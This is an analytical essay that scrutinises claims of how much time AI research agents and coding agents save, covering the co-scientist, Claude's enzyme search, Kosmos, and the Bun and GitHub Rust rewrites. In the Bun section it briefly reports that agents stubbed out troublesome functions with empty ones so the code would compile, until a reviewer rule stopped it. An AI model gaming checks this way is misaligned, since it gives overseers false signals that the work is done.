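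The 2023 paper lacked the last step. At the time, the researchers thought that cf-PICIs could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later found that cf-PICIs can also pick up tails floating outside cells, which gives them a much wider choice of phages and so of bacteria. The system had to get from the idea that cf-PICIs take tails to the idea that they take them from many kinds of phage and reach new species that way. This doesn't look like a large step for someone who knows that tails determine the host, but the people who knew most about cf-PICIs had not made it when they wrote the paper.

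New Scientist concluded that the system "was fed everything it needed to find the answer", according to a copy of the article published by Fanatical Futurist (2025). Penadés did not really disagree. In an excerpt reprinted in Kowatek's *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?*, he said that "everything was already published, but in different bits", and he credited the system with putting them together. He added that the team had tried other AI systems on the market and none had found the answer, and that some failed even when given the paper that described it. He had received no funding from Google.

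The other systems' failures are the best reply to the charge that the answer was already available, because they suggest that finding it took more than looking something up, at least for the models of early 2025. But New Scientist also offered a less flattering explanation, that the system may have missed the apparent limitation that had stopped the humans. A newcomer to the laboratory might have made the same suggestion for the same reason. The right answer alone doesn't show whether the system recognized that the assumption was wrong or never noticed it, though the suggestion would have been useful to Penadés either way.

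Exactly what the team gave the system is harder to establish. Gottweis and colleagues wrote in *Nature* that it had "only minimal background information". Levey listed web searches, research papers, databases and "private documents submitted manually" among its sources, but did not say what those documents were. The two descriptions are compatible if there were few documents. The 2023 paper was public, so the system might have found it anyway, but giving it the paper would have shown it which of many thousands of phage papers mattered most.

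The human baseline was unusually strong in expertise. Penadés's group discovered cf-PICIs, so the system matched some of the world's best experts on this subject, whereas Microsoft's diagnosis program was compared with generalists working outside their specialties. But nobody measured how fast other people could have done the same task. A fairer test would have given several phage biologists from other laboratories the same prompt, the 2023 paper and two days. If half of them had reached the right hypothesis, the well-posed question would have explained much of the system's success. The result would have been far more impressive than the comparison with ten years if none of them had.

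A single success is also weak evidence of how often the system gets such things right. Gottweis and colleagues ran a small comparison in which experts ranked the output of four AI systems on 11 research goals. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, where 1 is the top place. But the average over any four ranked systems is 2.5, so its lead was slim, and Gottweis and colleagues called for larger studies.

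### How the wording changed

Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues (2025) described the result carefully in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*. They wrote that the question "took years to resolve experimentally" and that the system's top-ranked hypothesis matched the mechanism they had confirmed. They were crediting the AI with a hypothesis, not with the experiments that took years. When the paper came out in *Cell*, Penadés, Gottweis and colleagues had dropped the word "novel" from its title.

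Imperial's news article introduced the ten-year figure, using it for how long the team had been pondering a topic. It also quoted Penadés saying that the algorithm had proposed the hypothesis his team reached through years of painstaking research, "but in a fraction of the time". A reader could easily miss that this compares the time the algorithm took to propose an idea with the time the team took to propose and prove it.

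Live Science's headline removed what was left of the distinction, saying that the system had "cracked" a "10-year superbug problem" in two days. The article didn't mention until well below the headline that experiments would still have been needed. Slashdot went further, using "solved" in its headline. The Independent was more restrained, but its report that the researchers could "recreate their own work much more quickly" was still overstated, because the system recreated only the idea, not the laboratory work.

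Google's later accounts of the episode differ. In *Nature*, Gottweis and colleagues reported the two days without a human time for comparison, and called the episode a recapitulation. Two months after Google announced that paper, Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) brought back the long baseline, opening with a team that "took most of a decade" to work out how a family of superbugs spreads resistance. (The cf-PICIs are pieces of DNA that move between bacteria, not superbugs, which are resistant bacteria.) The essay's main argument, that AI agents have made ideas easy to produce while testing them remains slow and expensive, undermines this comparison. Testing is slow, it says, partly because cells take as long to grow as they ever did.

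### Twenty-one hours of Claude agents

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a biological discovery made with its Claude model. Unlike Penadés's team, Anthropic did not already know the answer. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the model as working "autonomously", with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Researchers first noticed it because of a distinctive series of repeats in its DNA.

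*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes how the agents searched a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Conventional software sorts such data by features chosen beforehand and misses oddities that fall outside them. Yoon and colleagues wanted to know whether language models would notice these oddities, as a human expert might.

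While reading the DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme in a phage, an agent wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It then counted the repeats and searched the literature for anything similar. The pattern was a row of units about 200 DNA letters long, beside the enzyme's gene and a partner gene. Anthropic named the combination ART.

Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, took the details of the run from the preprint: 949 agent sessions over 21.5 hours, without human input. Multiplying the two gives the agent-hours:

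949 × 21.5 ≈ 20,400

At 2,000 hours a year, 20,400 hours is about ten years of full-time work, although an agent's hour and a person's are not interchangeable. The figure is also an upper limit, because agents opened new sessions as the search went on, and those that started late cannot have lasted the full 21.5 hours. The run used 215.6 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Over 20,400 hours, that is about three tokens a second, which is very slow for a language model. At an assumed 50 a second, the same tokens would take about 1,200 hours. Agents also spend time waiting for searches and programs to finish, so the real total is probably between 1,200 and 20,400 hours.

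The 21.5-hour run produced 19 reports for people to read. Anthropic's scientists then did the laboratory work and found that the phage's repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. They have not shown that the enzyme is active, and nobody knows what ART does. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London, quoted in Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), said that the gap between an interesting pattern and useful knowledge "is where most of the work lives". As with the co-scientist, the reported time includes producing the idea but not the later work, which usually takes longest.

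The objection came from Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had used Claude extensively during his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen. He told CNN that his unpublished research described the same patterns in viruses and called it "essentially the same finding" (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). Drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems were on his private Claude account. According to Recul, Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and says that he could not prove it. He thinks it more likely that people supplied much more prior knowledge and guidance than "autonomous discovery" implies.

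Anthropic did not answer CNN's request for comment. In its account of the search, the company says its people wrote the initial prompt and did the later laboratory work, and the agents decided for themselves which candidates looked interesting.

Outsiders cannot check Mestre's claim while his research is unpublished. The point about guidance is easier to assess. Someone at Anthropic chose reverse transcriptases, a family that has already given biologists valuable tools, and earlier studies had identified the particular enzyme in ART. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and said that such systems do "grunt work" very well when experts direct them. Choosing well where to look is a real contribution, and the 21.5 hours don't include the time that choice took. But the choice doesn't explain how an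 agent spotted the repeats, and the session transcripts that Yoon and colleagues describe support Anthropic's account of that step.

If Mestre is right about the overlap, and if his files played no part in the search, then Claude independently reached a result that a specialist had reached but not published. The co-scientist's answer was impressive for the same reason. Anthropic could no longer claim to have been first, but the result would be decent evidence of Claude's ability. It would also provide a human baseline for the 21.5 hours, a doctoral project, though anyone who used it would first have to find out how much of the doctorate went into this one finding.

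## The Kosmos research agent: six months of work in a day

For the co-scientist's hypothesis and Claude's enzyme search, nobody has published how long people needed to do the same work. Edison Scientific, a company spun out of the non-profit FutureHouse, did try to estimate how long people would need to do the work of Kosmos, another AI research system, which it launched in November 2025. In the launch post, *Kosmos*, Rodriques and Hinks (2025) reported that early users thought the system could do in one day what would take them six months.

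Two calculations support the claim, one based on a survey of seven scientists and the other on a tally of the papers Kosmos read and the analyses it ran. Both produce counterfactual estimates of how long people would have needed for work that only the AI did.

### What happens in a run

A scientist gives Kosmos a research objective and a dataset of up to about five gigabytes, and cannot intervene until the run ends. The company's technical report, *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025), describes runs of up to 12 hours, divided into cycles. In each cycle, agents built on language models carry out up to ten tasks in parallel. Some agents search the literature, while others write and run code on the data. Kosmos adds summaries of the results to a shared record, which its developers call a world model, and uses it to choose the next tasks. The shared record is meant to keep Kosmos from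 losing coherence after a limited number of steps, as earlier research agents tended to do.

In an average run, Kosmos reads 1,500 papers in 36 literature searches and runs 42,000 lines of code in 166 analyses. At the end, it writes three or four reports in which every statement links to a paper or to the code behind it.

One run aimed to explain why neurons in the entorhinal cortex, one of the first places that Alzheimer's disease affects, are so vulnerable to ageing. It used data on gene activity in the brains of mice aged 6 to 28 months. Kosmos found that the activity of one gene in these neurons fell with age. The gene makes a flippase, an enzyme that helps keep certain fat molecules on the inside of the cell membrane. Kosmos then checked whether related genes made up for the loss and found that the activity of nine of them had declined too. When those fat molecules are on the outside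 of a cell, they signal the brain's immune cells to eat it, so Kosmos proposed that ageing neurons lose their flippases and the immune cells then eat them. The researchers who had collected the data had not thought of this. Mitchener and colleagues found a weaker version of the same pattern in another group's mouse data.

People had done much of the work before these runs began. For a study of type 2 diabetes, they gave Kosmos two merged tables of genetic evidence and a dictionary explaining the columns. The prompt included a request to rank the genetic variants and a list of criteria that covered all the main components of the score Kosmos produced. Kosmos only had to combine these components into a formula, though Mitchener and colleagues write that it devised the score "without explicit instruction". For a study of solar cells, the instructions included a warning that "Kosmos previously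 miscalculated fill factors", a measure of how well a cell performs, and a note on which values to trust. Someone had evidently found the error in an earlier run, and the 12 hours don't include the time spent finding it.

### Seven scientists' estimates

The scientists in the survey had each supplied a research objective and received the output of a 20-cycle run. On average, they estimated that the findings would have taken them 6.14 months, with a standard deviation of 2.49 months. The usual 95% interval for an average of seven answers is:

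6.14 ± 2.447 × 2.49 / √7 = 6.14 ± 2.30

That gives a range of about 3.8 to 8.4 months. It allows for chance differences between respondents but not for a shared bias, which they may well have had. Mitchener and colleagues don't name the seven respondents, but most of them probably came from the ten people credited with evaluating Kosmos's output scientifically, all of whom are authors of the report. Rodriques and Hinks concede that human estimates of time saved are "intrinsically suspect", and experiments with software developers have confirmed this.

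The respondents knew their subjects, which makes them a stronger human baseline than generalists would have been. They came from what Mitchener and colleagues call leading academic groups, and some had collected the data themselves. However, they had to assume their usual workflow "without AI tools" when answering the questionnaire. Many laboratories already used chatbots to write analysis code in 2025, so the respondents may have described slower work than that of a laboratory deciding whether to pay for a Kosmos run.

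The questionnaire also asked the scientists to give their estimates in elapsed calendar time. They were to imagine that their laboratory had received the data on January 1 and say how long it would take to generate findings like those in the report. A separate question asked how many full-time employees would be working on the project.

Mitchener and colleagues do not say whether they combined the two answers. The 6.14 months is most likely the plain average of the first answer, because Rodriques and Hinks describe asking users how much time they would have needed and do not mention staffing. If so, the figure is the calendar time a laboratory would need for the project. Rodriques and Hinks nevertheless present it as six months' work by one doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher, which is right only if the laboratories would have assigned one full-time person on average. One researcher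 working half-time on the project would do about three months of work in that period, while 1.7 full-time employees, an example from the questionnaire, would do more than ten.

Asking separately about staffing was good practice, and publishing the seven pairs of answers would settle the matter.

The survey also covered shorter runs, which the scientists judged without knowing how long each had been. Their estimates roughly doubled between the fifth cycle and the twentieth, so four times as many cycles produced only about twice as much work, although Rodriques and Hinks call this linear scaling. By these estimates, the first five cycles were worth about 0.6 months each and the next fifteen about 0.2 months each. Rodriques and Hinks expect that the value of a run might eventually fall as it gets longer, because longer runs are more likely to pursue spurious correlations.

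### Counting papers and analyses

The tally avoids asking anyone for an overall impression. It assumes that an expert takes 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours to complete an analysis:

1,500 × 0.25 hours + 166 × 2 hours = 375 + 332 = 707 hours

At 174 hours a month, this comes to 4.1 months of full-time work. Unlike the survey figure, it is clearly labour time.

More than half of the total is reading time, and few experts would read 1,500 papers to analyse one dataset in their own field, because they already know much of the literature and can dismiss many papers by title. If an expert needed to read only 50 of them, the total would fall to about two months. The total could also be too low, since 15 minutes is quick for a full scientific paper. At 30 minutes each, it would slightly exceed the survey's average.

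| Assumptions | Human hours | Months | Ratio to a 12-hour run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edison's tally | 707 | 4.1 | 59 |
| 50 papers instead of 1,500 | 344.5 | 2.0 | 29 |
| 30 minutes per paper | 1,082 | 6.2 | 90 |
| 50 papers and 36 analyses | 84.5 | 0.5 | 7 |

The last row is based only on work that ends up in the reports. A run typically yields three or four discoveries, each based on eight or nine of the agents' searches and analyses, so at most 36 out of about 200 support a discovery. The rest may have been checks or dead ends. Human researchers have dead ends too, so half a month is too low an estimate for most projects. But an estimate that counts every paper credits an AI system with more work for each one it reads, whether or not the paper helps. A less efficient version of Kosmos that needed 3,000 papers to reach the same conclusions would appear to have done more work.

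The figure of two hours per analysis also has a weak basis. Rodriques and Hinks say it is in line with estimates by METR, an organization that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, but those estimates were for software engineering. Later in the same post, they call METR's approach "likely overly simplistic", partly because of the Kosmos result.

All the ratios in the table compare human labour with wall-clock time. Kosmos runs up to ten tasks at once, so a 12-hour run contains at most about 120 agent-hours. Dividing the 707 hours by 120 gives a ratio of about 6. Much of the size of the larger ratios comes from running tasks in parallel.

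### How much of the output was right

Mitchener and colleagues had experts check 102 statements from three Kosmos reports. The experts, who could not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited, repeated analyses and searched the literature themselves. They judged 79.4% of the statements accurate.

Evaluators supported 85.5% of the statements about data analysis and 82.1% of those about the literature, but only 57.9% of those that interpreted or combined results. The only whole numbers that fit all these percentages are 47 of 55, 23 of 28 and 11 of 19. With only 19 statements in the last group, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The test for interpretations was also fairly lenient, because evaluators had to assume that the underlying results were correct and decide only whether the conclusion followed.

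Some errors were basic. One report described a very strong correlation in a group of mice, but the evaluator found that the agent had apparently mixed up values for some of the animals. The real correlation was weak and not statistically significant. Mitchener and colleagues think the errors of interpretation probably arose because Kosmos tends to confuse statistical significance with scientific value.

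Multiplying the estimate of 6.14 months by the accuracy rate of 0.794 gives 4.9 months, which is too generous because a user does not know in advance which fifth of the statements is wrong. A false interpretation can also do more damage than a wrong number, since it may lead a laboratory to run months of useless experiments.

Review time is a better basis for the correction. If a scientist repeated the 24 to 36 searches and analyses behind a run's discoveries, at the tally's rate of two hours each, checking would take 48 to 72 hours. Adding that to the 12-hour run lowers the ratio from 59 to between 8 and 12. The scientist could save time by following Kosmos's links to the original code, but would need more time to judge whether the findings were new or important. Mitchener and colleagues list this as a limitation, saying that the search for valuable discoveries takes a lot of time and depends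 on people with considerable expertise.

According to the launch post, Kosmos also "often goes down rabbit holes" and pursues findings that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant. The developers therefore often run it several times on the same objective, at a launch price of $200 a run, and somebody has to read all the results. In a study of Alzheimer's disease, Kosmos ran for 35 cycles, but its report after the eighth was more coherent. Mitchener and colleagues wrote new titles and summaries by hand, based on that earlier report, and Kosmos used them to produce the final version of the discovery they present.

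### The findings that had taken people four months

Rodriques and Hinks's best argument relies on work people had actually done, rather than on anyone imagining how long it would take. In three of the seven discoveries in the technical report, Kosmos reached conclusions that human researchers had already reached. Rodriques and Hinks put the original work at about four months in each case.

The first concerned mice whose brains were protected from injury by cooling. Kosmos received the same chemical measurements as the original team and identified the same process, the recycling of the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Nine of its top 15 molecules matched the team's, and the sizes of the changes were almost identical. The second concerned solar cells. Like the researchers, Kosmos identified humidity during heating as the most important factor. It also found a relationship that they had not reported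 but later confirmed.

In the third, Kosmos looked for mathematical patterns in the wiring of the brains of five species. It found the main patterns, but for one of the two measures its estimates matched the published values only loosely. The original paper was public before the training cutoff of the models Kosmos used, so the models might have learned the answer from it. Mitchener and colleagues repeated the run with older models and got the main findings again, which makes this explanation unlikely.

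These are proper comparisons of AI and human work on the same data, and they make it hard to dismiss the claim of months as flattery from early users. The four-month figure is still uncertain. It probably comes from the questionnaire, which asked scientists how long an earlier claim had taken them after they had collected the data, again in elapsed calendar time. Rodriques and Hinks themselves ask what fraction of the scientists' time went into the discoveries. If it was half, the labour time was two months. The close match with the tally's 4.1 months is therefore less reassuring, because the four months are probably calendar time and the tally measures full-time labour.

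The prompts also gave Kosmos a head start. The prompt for the brain-wiring study asked it to investigate how the measurements were distributed and, if possible, to relate them to one another, and the published findings were about those distributions and relationships. The original researchers may have spent part of their four months deciding to ask these questions. Three successes that the developers chose to present also do not show how often a run fails to find what people found.

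### An outside test, and the claim in 2026

An independent test in the month Kosmos launched gave mixed results. Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, checked three hypotheses that Kosmos generated about radiation biology. They asked whether the genes Kosmos picked predicted outcomes better than genes picked at random.

The first hypothesis was that cells with more active DNA-repair genes would respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a gene that helps prevent cancer. The data covered only four cell lines and showed a weak relationship in the opposite direction. About 76% of random gene sets showed a relationship at least as strong, so Nusrat and Nusrat rejected the hypothesis.

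The second named two genes as predictors of how breast cancer cells respond to radiation. One performed no better than many random genes. The other, CDO1, had a correlation of 0.70 with the response across 16 cell lines, and only 0.39% of random genes did as well. Nusrat and Nusrat counted this as a well-supported discovery. But their test is less demanding than it sounds, because it used the same data as Kosmos. The genome has about 20,000 genes, and 0.39% of them is nearly 80, so a program that searched them all would probably find one like CDO1 by chance. A test on new cell lines would be stronger.

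The third hypothesis was that a set of 12 genes could predict whether prostate cancer would return after treatment. In 248 patients, the set ranked risk better than about 98% of random gene sets, but the difference in risk it identified was not unusually large. Nusrat and Nusrat called the result uncertain. Three hypotheses are too few to estimate an error rate. The study tests the quality threshold but not the claim about six months of work, because Nusrat and Nusrat did not time any human researchers.

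Roberts, Abrams and colleagues (2026) later made a similar speed claim in *OpenScientist*. They reported that an open-source research agent completed in minutes analyses that would otherwise take "weeks to months of human time and expertise". This only weakly corroborates the Kosmos estimate, because four of the authors also worked on the Kosmos report, and three of those four had evaluated Kosmos's output. Roberts and colleagues did include randomized data as a control, which is a useful safeguard, and their system distinguished real patterns from the random ones.

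Edison's own wording became less careful. In *Accelerating Science at Scale* (May 2026), Laurent, Narayanan and colleagues wrote that Kosmos completes the equivalent of six months of research in a day "with 80% reproducibility", no longer mentioning that the six months came from users' estimates. The 79.4% is the share of statements that evaluators judged accurate, not a measure of reproducibility. Mitchener and colleagues had warned that separate runs on the same objective may not make the same discoveries.

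Two days later, White, Skarlinski and colleagues (2026), in *How We Built Kosmos*, called the version in the technical report "Legacy Kosmos" and said it "worked for days" on a single prompt, rather than up to 12 hours. The new version writes its own code and discusses the work with scientists as it goes. It may well make fewer mistakes, since the underlying models have improved a great deal since 2025. But the six-month and 79.4% figures were measured on the old version, and White and colleagues give no new figure for either.

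## Software projects: estimates of the years an engineer would have needed

Seven scientists supplied the estimate of six months for Kosmos. For the large software projects of 2026, the engineer who directed the AI is usually the only person estimating how long the work would have taken a human. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay on how much AI already speeds up the company's own work, describes more than 800 fixes that Claude shipped in April 2026. They reduced one class of API errors (failures when one program calls another) by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing Claude estimated that a person would have taken four years.

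The claim has since circulated as four years of work done in four days. Anthropic published no running time and said only that the fixes shipped in April, so the four days did not come from Anthropic. If the work filled the whole month, the ratio of calendar times is about 49. With four days it is 365, which makes Claude look more than seven times faster. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a newsletter article, made a smaller change by attributing the four-year estimate to "engineers", which makes one person's guess look like a view that several people reached.

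At 2,000 hours a year, the guess of four years comes to 8,000 hours, or about ten hours per fix. Anthropic explains the figure by saying that fixing other people's bugs is slow, and ten hours is believable for someone who has to learn unfamiliar code each time. But this makes the human baseline a single outsider fixing everyone's bugs in turn. The people who wrote the code might have needed an hour or two for each. The fixes also dealt with one class of error, so many of them were probably alike, and a person would have become quicker after the first fifty.

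Anthropic presents the fixes as work that "simply wouldn't have happened otherwise", including cleanup that engineers had long put off, so they also didn't save anyone four years. If the company had thought the cleanup was worth four years of an engineer's time, it could have assigned someone to it. The thousandfold drop in errors is better evidence of what Claude achieved, because it was measured. Anthropic doesn't say how many hours the engineer spent supervising or how long colleagues spent on review, though it says that human code review has become a bottleneck.

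The essay gives times for both Claude and people in another case. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the debugging setting responsible in about two hours. Anthropic puts the normal time at two to three days, which makes Claude 8 to 12 times as fast, counting eight-hour working days. The human time is still an estimate, but engineers track down crashes regularly and have a fair idea of how long it takes, whereas nobody has that experience with 800 fixes in a row.

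### The 52-fold speedup

Anthropic gives every new model the same test. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. It can rewrite, run and time the code repeatedly. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic says a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

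AI made test code that trains a small model run 52 times faster. People often retell this as AI training itself 52 times faster. But the possible speedup depends on how slow the code was to begin with, and engineers have presumably removed the obvious waste from the code that trains Claude itself. Anthropic warns in a footnote that the result "should not be read as a real-world training speedup".

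The 52 isn't a speed ratio between a person and Claude either. It describes how fast the finished code runs, and Anthropic doesn't report how long Claude took to write it. To compare times, one would need to know how long a person takes to reach 52. If every further fourfold gain took as long as the first, the calculation would be:

log 52 / log 4 ≈ 2.85

2.85 × (4 to 8 hours) ≈ 11 to 23 hours

This is generous to the researcher, because the easy gains usually come first and many people might never reach 52. Anthropic calls Claude "superhuman" at this kind of work. The test supports that claim when the comparison is with a skilled researcher who has one working day, but Anthropic doesn't say how many researchers tried the task or whether anyone kept going for a week. The rise from 3 to 52 is better supported, since both models did the same task.

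Anthropic also describes a research project that people and agents both attempted. It tested how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, on a scale from 0% (the weak model's own performance) to 100% (the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers). Two researchers reached 23% in about a week. A group of Claude agents reached 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. If the researchers worked 40 hours each, the agents used ten times as many hours, and nobody knows whether the researchers would have reached 97% in 800 hours. Humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

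### Bun: 535,000 lines in 11 days

Bun is a toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs. Most of its code used to be in Zig, a programming language in which programmers manage memory themselves, and their mistakes kept causing crashes and memory leaks. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects many of those mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator used Claude to move all 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

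Few people are better placed than Sumner to make that guess. He wrote the first version of Bun alone in a year, starting with a line-by-line translation of another program, so he has done the same kind of work himself. But he was also describing his employer's product. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an Anthropic model that was not yet public.

Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One would translate a file, two others would look for mistakes, and a fourth would apply the corrections. Sumner's figures allow several ratios, with three people working for a year counted as 6,000 hours:

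| Human time | AI time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year, calendar | 11 days until the new code replaced the old | 33 |
| 1 year, calendar | 45 days until a released product used it | 8 |
| 6,000 hours of labour | 264 hours of wall-clock time | 23 |
| 6,000 hours of labour | at most 16,900 agent-hours | at least 0.36 |

The last row assumes that all 64 copies ran the whole time, though 64 was the peak. The copies wrote 690 million tokens. At an assumed 50 tokens a second, that would take about 3,800 hours and give a ratio of 1.6. So each copy did very roughly as much in an hour as an engineer would have in Sumner's estimate, and the project was fast because dozens of copies ran day and night. At list prices the tokens cost about $165,000, which is probably much less than three experienced engineers cost for a year.

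The second row is included because the 11 days end when Sumner merged the new code, before being confident enough to release it. The first product to use it was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on June 17. Willison (2026), a programmer, found the number of an unreleased Bun version inside a copy of Claude Code in July. After the merge, Bun's developers fixed 19 known regressions (things the rewrite had broken) and went through 11 rounds of security review. If the year in the estimate includes such work, 8 is a fairer ratio than 33.

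Before the translation began, Sumner spent three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig patterns in Rust. For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the agents' output and changed their instructions when something went wrong. Early on, the agents undid each other's work. Later they replaced troublesome functions with empty ones to get the code to compile, until a new rule for the reviewing agents stopped this. If this took ten hours a day, the rewrite used 110 hours of Sumner's time in place of 6,000 hours of labour, a ratio of about 55, not counting the later repairs. This ratio is probably the figure that matters most to a software company.

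The quality threshold was unusually clear. Bun's existing tests contained over a million checks and didn't depend on the language Bun was written in, and the new version passed all of them on six platforms. People had spent years writing those tests. A human team could have used them too, so they don't bias the comparison, but agents might do much worse on the many projects that have nothing like them.

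Doing the work by hand would have taken a year, with no new features or bug fixes in that time, and Sumner writes, "We never would've done that." The realistic alternative was to keep repairing the old code.

### GitHub: 800,000 lines in three and a half months

GitHub, the code-hosting company, moved the software that runs its Copilot programming agent to Rust in 2026. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the move took about 14.5 weeks and 128 batches of changes, which people reviewed while the company kept releasing new versions. If we assume that a team would have needed one to two years to do the same work by hand, the project took between 3.6 and 7.2 times less calendar time. Comparing labour would also require guessing the size of the team.

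Engineer Stephen Toub drove the project. The summary of his *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) describes a rewrite of this size as something that "wasn't affordable before agents". As with Bun, the rewrite probably wouldn't have happened without them.

GitHub promoted the project as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". In *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, Jovanović (2026) says this is true only in a narrow sense, because teammates reviewed the code and built the parts that connect it to other software. The comparison omits their hours and Toub's. The published cost of about $120,000 covers only the tokens.

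Jovanović also notes that no human read all 800,000 lines. At an assumed 400 lines an hour, reading them once would take one person 2,000 hours, or a full year of work. The saving therefore depends on trusting tests and AI reviewers to check code that nobody has read. This seems to have worked well enough for real products in both rewrites. But a company that required a human to read every line, as a maker of medical devices might, would get a much lower ratio from the same agents.

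| Project | Estimated human time | Source of the estimate | Published AI time | Likely without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API fixes | 4 years for one person | Supervising engineer | None | No |
| Bun | About 1 year for three engineers | Engineer who ran the project | 11 days | No |
| GitHub's agent software | 1 to 2 years for a team | Assumption | 14.5 weeks | Too expensive |

### How far off such estimates can be

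In early 2025 METR ran a randomized trial that measured this kind of judgement directly. The 16 developers who took part had worked on the large open-source projects in the study for about five years on average. They listed 246 tasks from those projects, such as bug fixes and new features, which took about two hours each. The developers first predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random whether they could use AI on it, and the developers recorded their screens as they worked. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Anthropic's models of the time.

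The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After finishing the tasks, they believed it had saved them 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI, with a margin of error from about 2% to 39%. The experts in economics and machine learning whom METR asked for forecasts had predicted cuts of nearly 40%.

The 19% slowdown is out of date. It was measured with the tools of early 2025, on developers who knew their projects so well that an assistant had little to add, and agents have improved a lot since. How badly the developers misjudged their own speed is more relevant to later claims. They thought their tasks took 0.80 times as long with AI, but the true figure was 1.19, so they were off by a factor of about 1.5. They made this error even though they had just done similar tasks with and without AI, whereas the engineers at Anthropic, Bun and GitHub did only the AI version.

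An error by a factor of 1.5 was enough to turn a slowdown into an apparent speedup, but it would make little difference to the Bun rewrite. Dividing Sumner's estimate of one year by 1.5 gives eight months, which lowers the calendar ratio from 33 to 22. Estimates of a year's work could be much further off than estimates of two hours' work. They could also be too low, since people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take (the planning fallacy), and three engineers rewriting Bun by hand might well have needed two years.

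METR tried to update its result with a second experiment, which began in August 2025 and involved 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026 it reported that developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (range: 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (range: 15% less to 9% more). METR considered both figures unreliable and thought they probably understated the speedup, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which were probably the tasks where it helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up. Some participants ran several agents at once, which made it unclear how much time they spent on each task.

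A rewrite like Bun's has an extreme form of the same problem, because nobody would volunteer to do it without AI. Sampling would solve part of this problem. If a typical API fix takes a person ten hours, Anthropic could have tested the four-year estimate quite well by paying engineers to do 20 of the 800 fixes, chosen at random, which would have taken about 200 hours.

Surveys can at least cover work that people would have done anyway. In a March 2026 poll, Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much more they produced on such work with Mythos Preview than without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, citing METR's research showing that developers overestimate such gains, and The Decoder included that caveat in its report. That is far below the ratios for the showcase projects, probably because the survey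 covers ordinary work, including meetings and decisions, and because people choose showcase projects for their size.

### When a model supplies the human time

Asking engineers is slow, so some researchers have a language model estimate how long a person would have needed. In November 2025 Anthropic published an analysis that used Claude to make these estimates for 100,000 conversations. Claude estimated that the tasks would take people about 90 minutes on average without AI, and that AI cut the time by about 80%, a fivefold speedup. The analysis left out the time people spent checking and correcting the answer after the conversation. An 80% cut turns 90 minutes into 18, so another 18 minutes of checking would halve the speedup to 2.5 times.

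Models' forecasts of their own running times are easier to check. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three agents how long each of 222 tasks would take them, then timed them on the same tasks in separate runs. Most of the forecasts were too long, including 83% of those by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which overestimated by a factor of about three on average. Two older models did worse in an earlier study, predicting roughly an hour and a half for almost every programming task, although one of them, GPT-5.5, finished in 17.5 minutes on average.

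In another preliminary study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko varied whose time the models were asked to estimate. Anthropic's Fable 5 estimated that a skilled human professional would take about four times as long as it would, and Sol estimated about three times as long. Changing "complete" to "finish" moved the answers by only about 10%, so the choice of verb did not explain the gap. The models expected to be no faster than people on short tasks but about ten times faster on long ones. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko were mainly interested in agents' sense of their own time, and did not compare the estimates for humans with measured human times.

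Asked about rebuilding LuaJIT, a program that runs Lua code at high speed, Fable 5 predicted 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 minutes for a person, a ratio of 500. The human estimate equals 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time work. The models occasionally named the individual who had first done a task, so their estimates may reflect how long the original project took, including design and failed attempts, rather than how long it would take to copy the finished program. The ten-year figure in the co-scientist story had the same flaw.

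These errors can multiply. Suppose Sol expects a task to take it 30 minutes and a person 90, a ratio of three. Its forecasts are three times too long, so it finishes in ten minutes. Dividing the estimated 90 minutes by the measured ten gives a ratio of nine. If Sol overestimates people's times by the same factor as its own, the person would have needed 30 minutes, and the true ratio is three.

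## The GDPval test of office work: a hundred times faster before review

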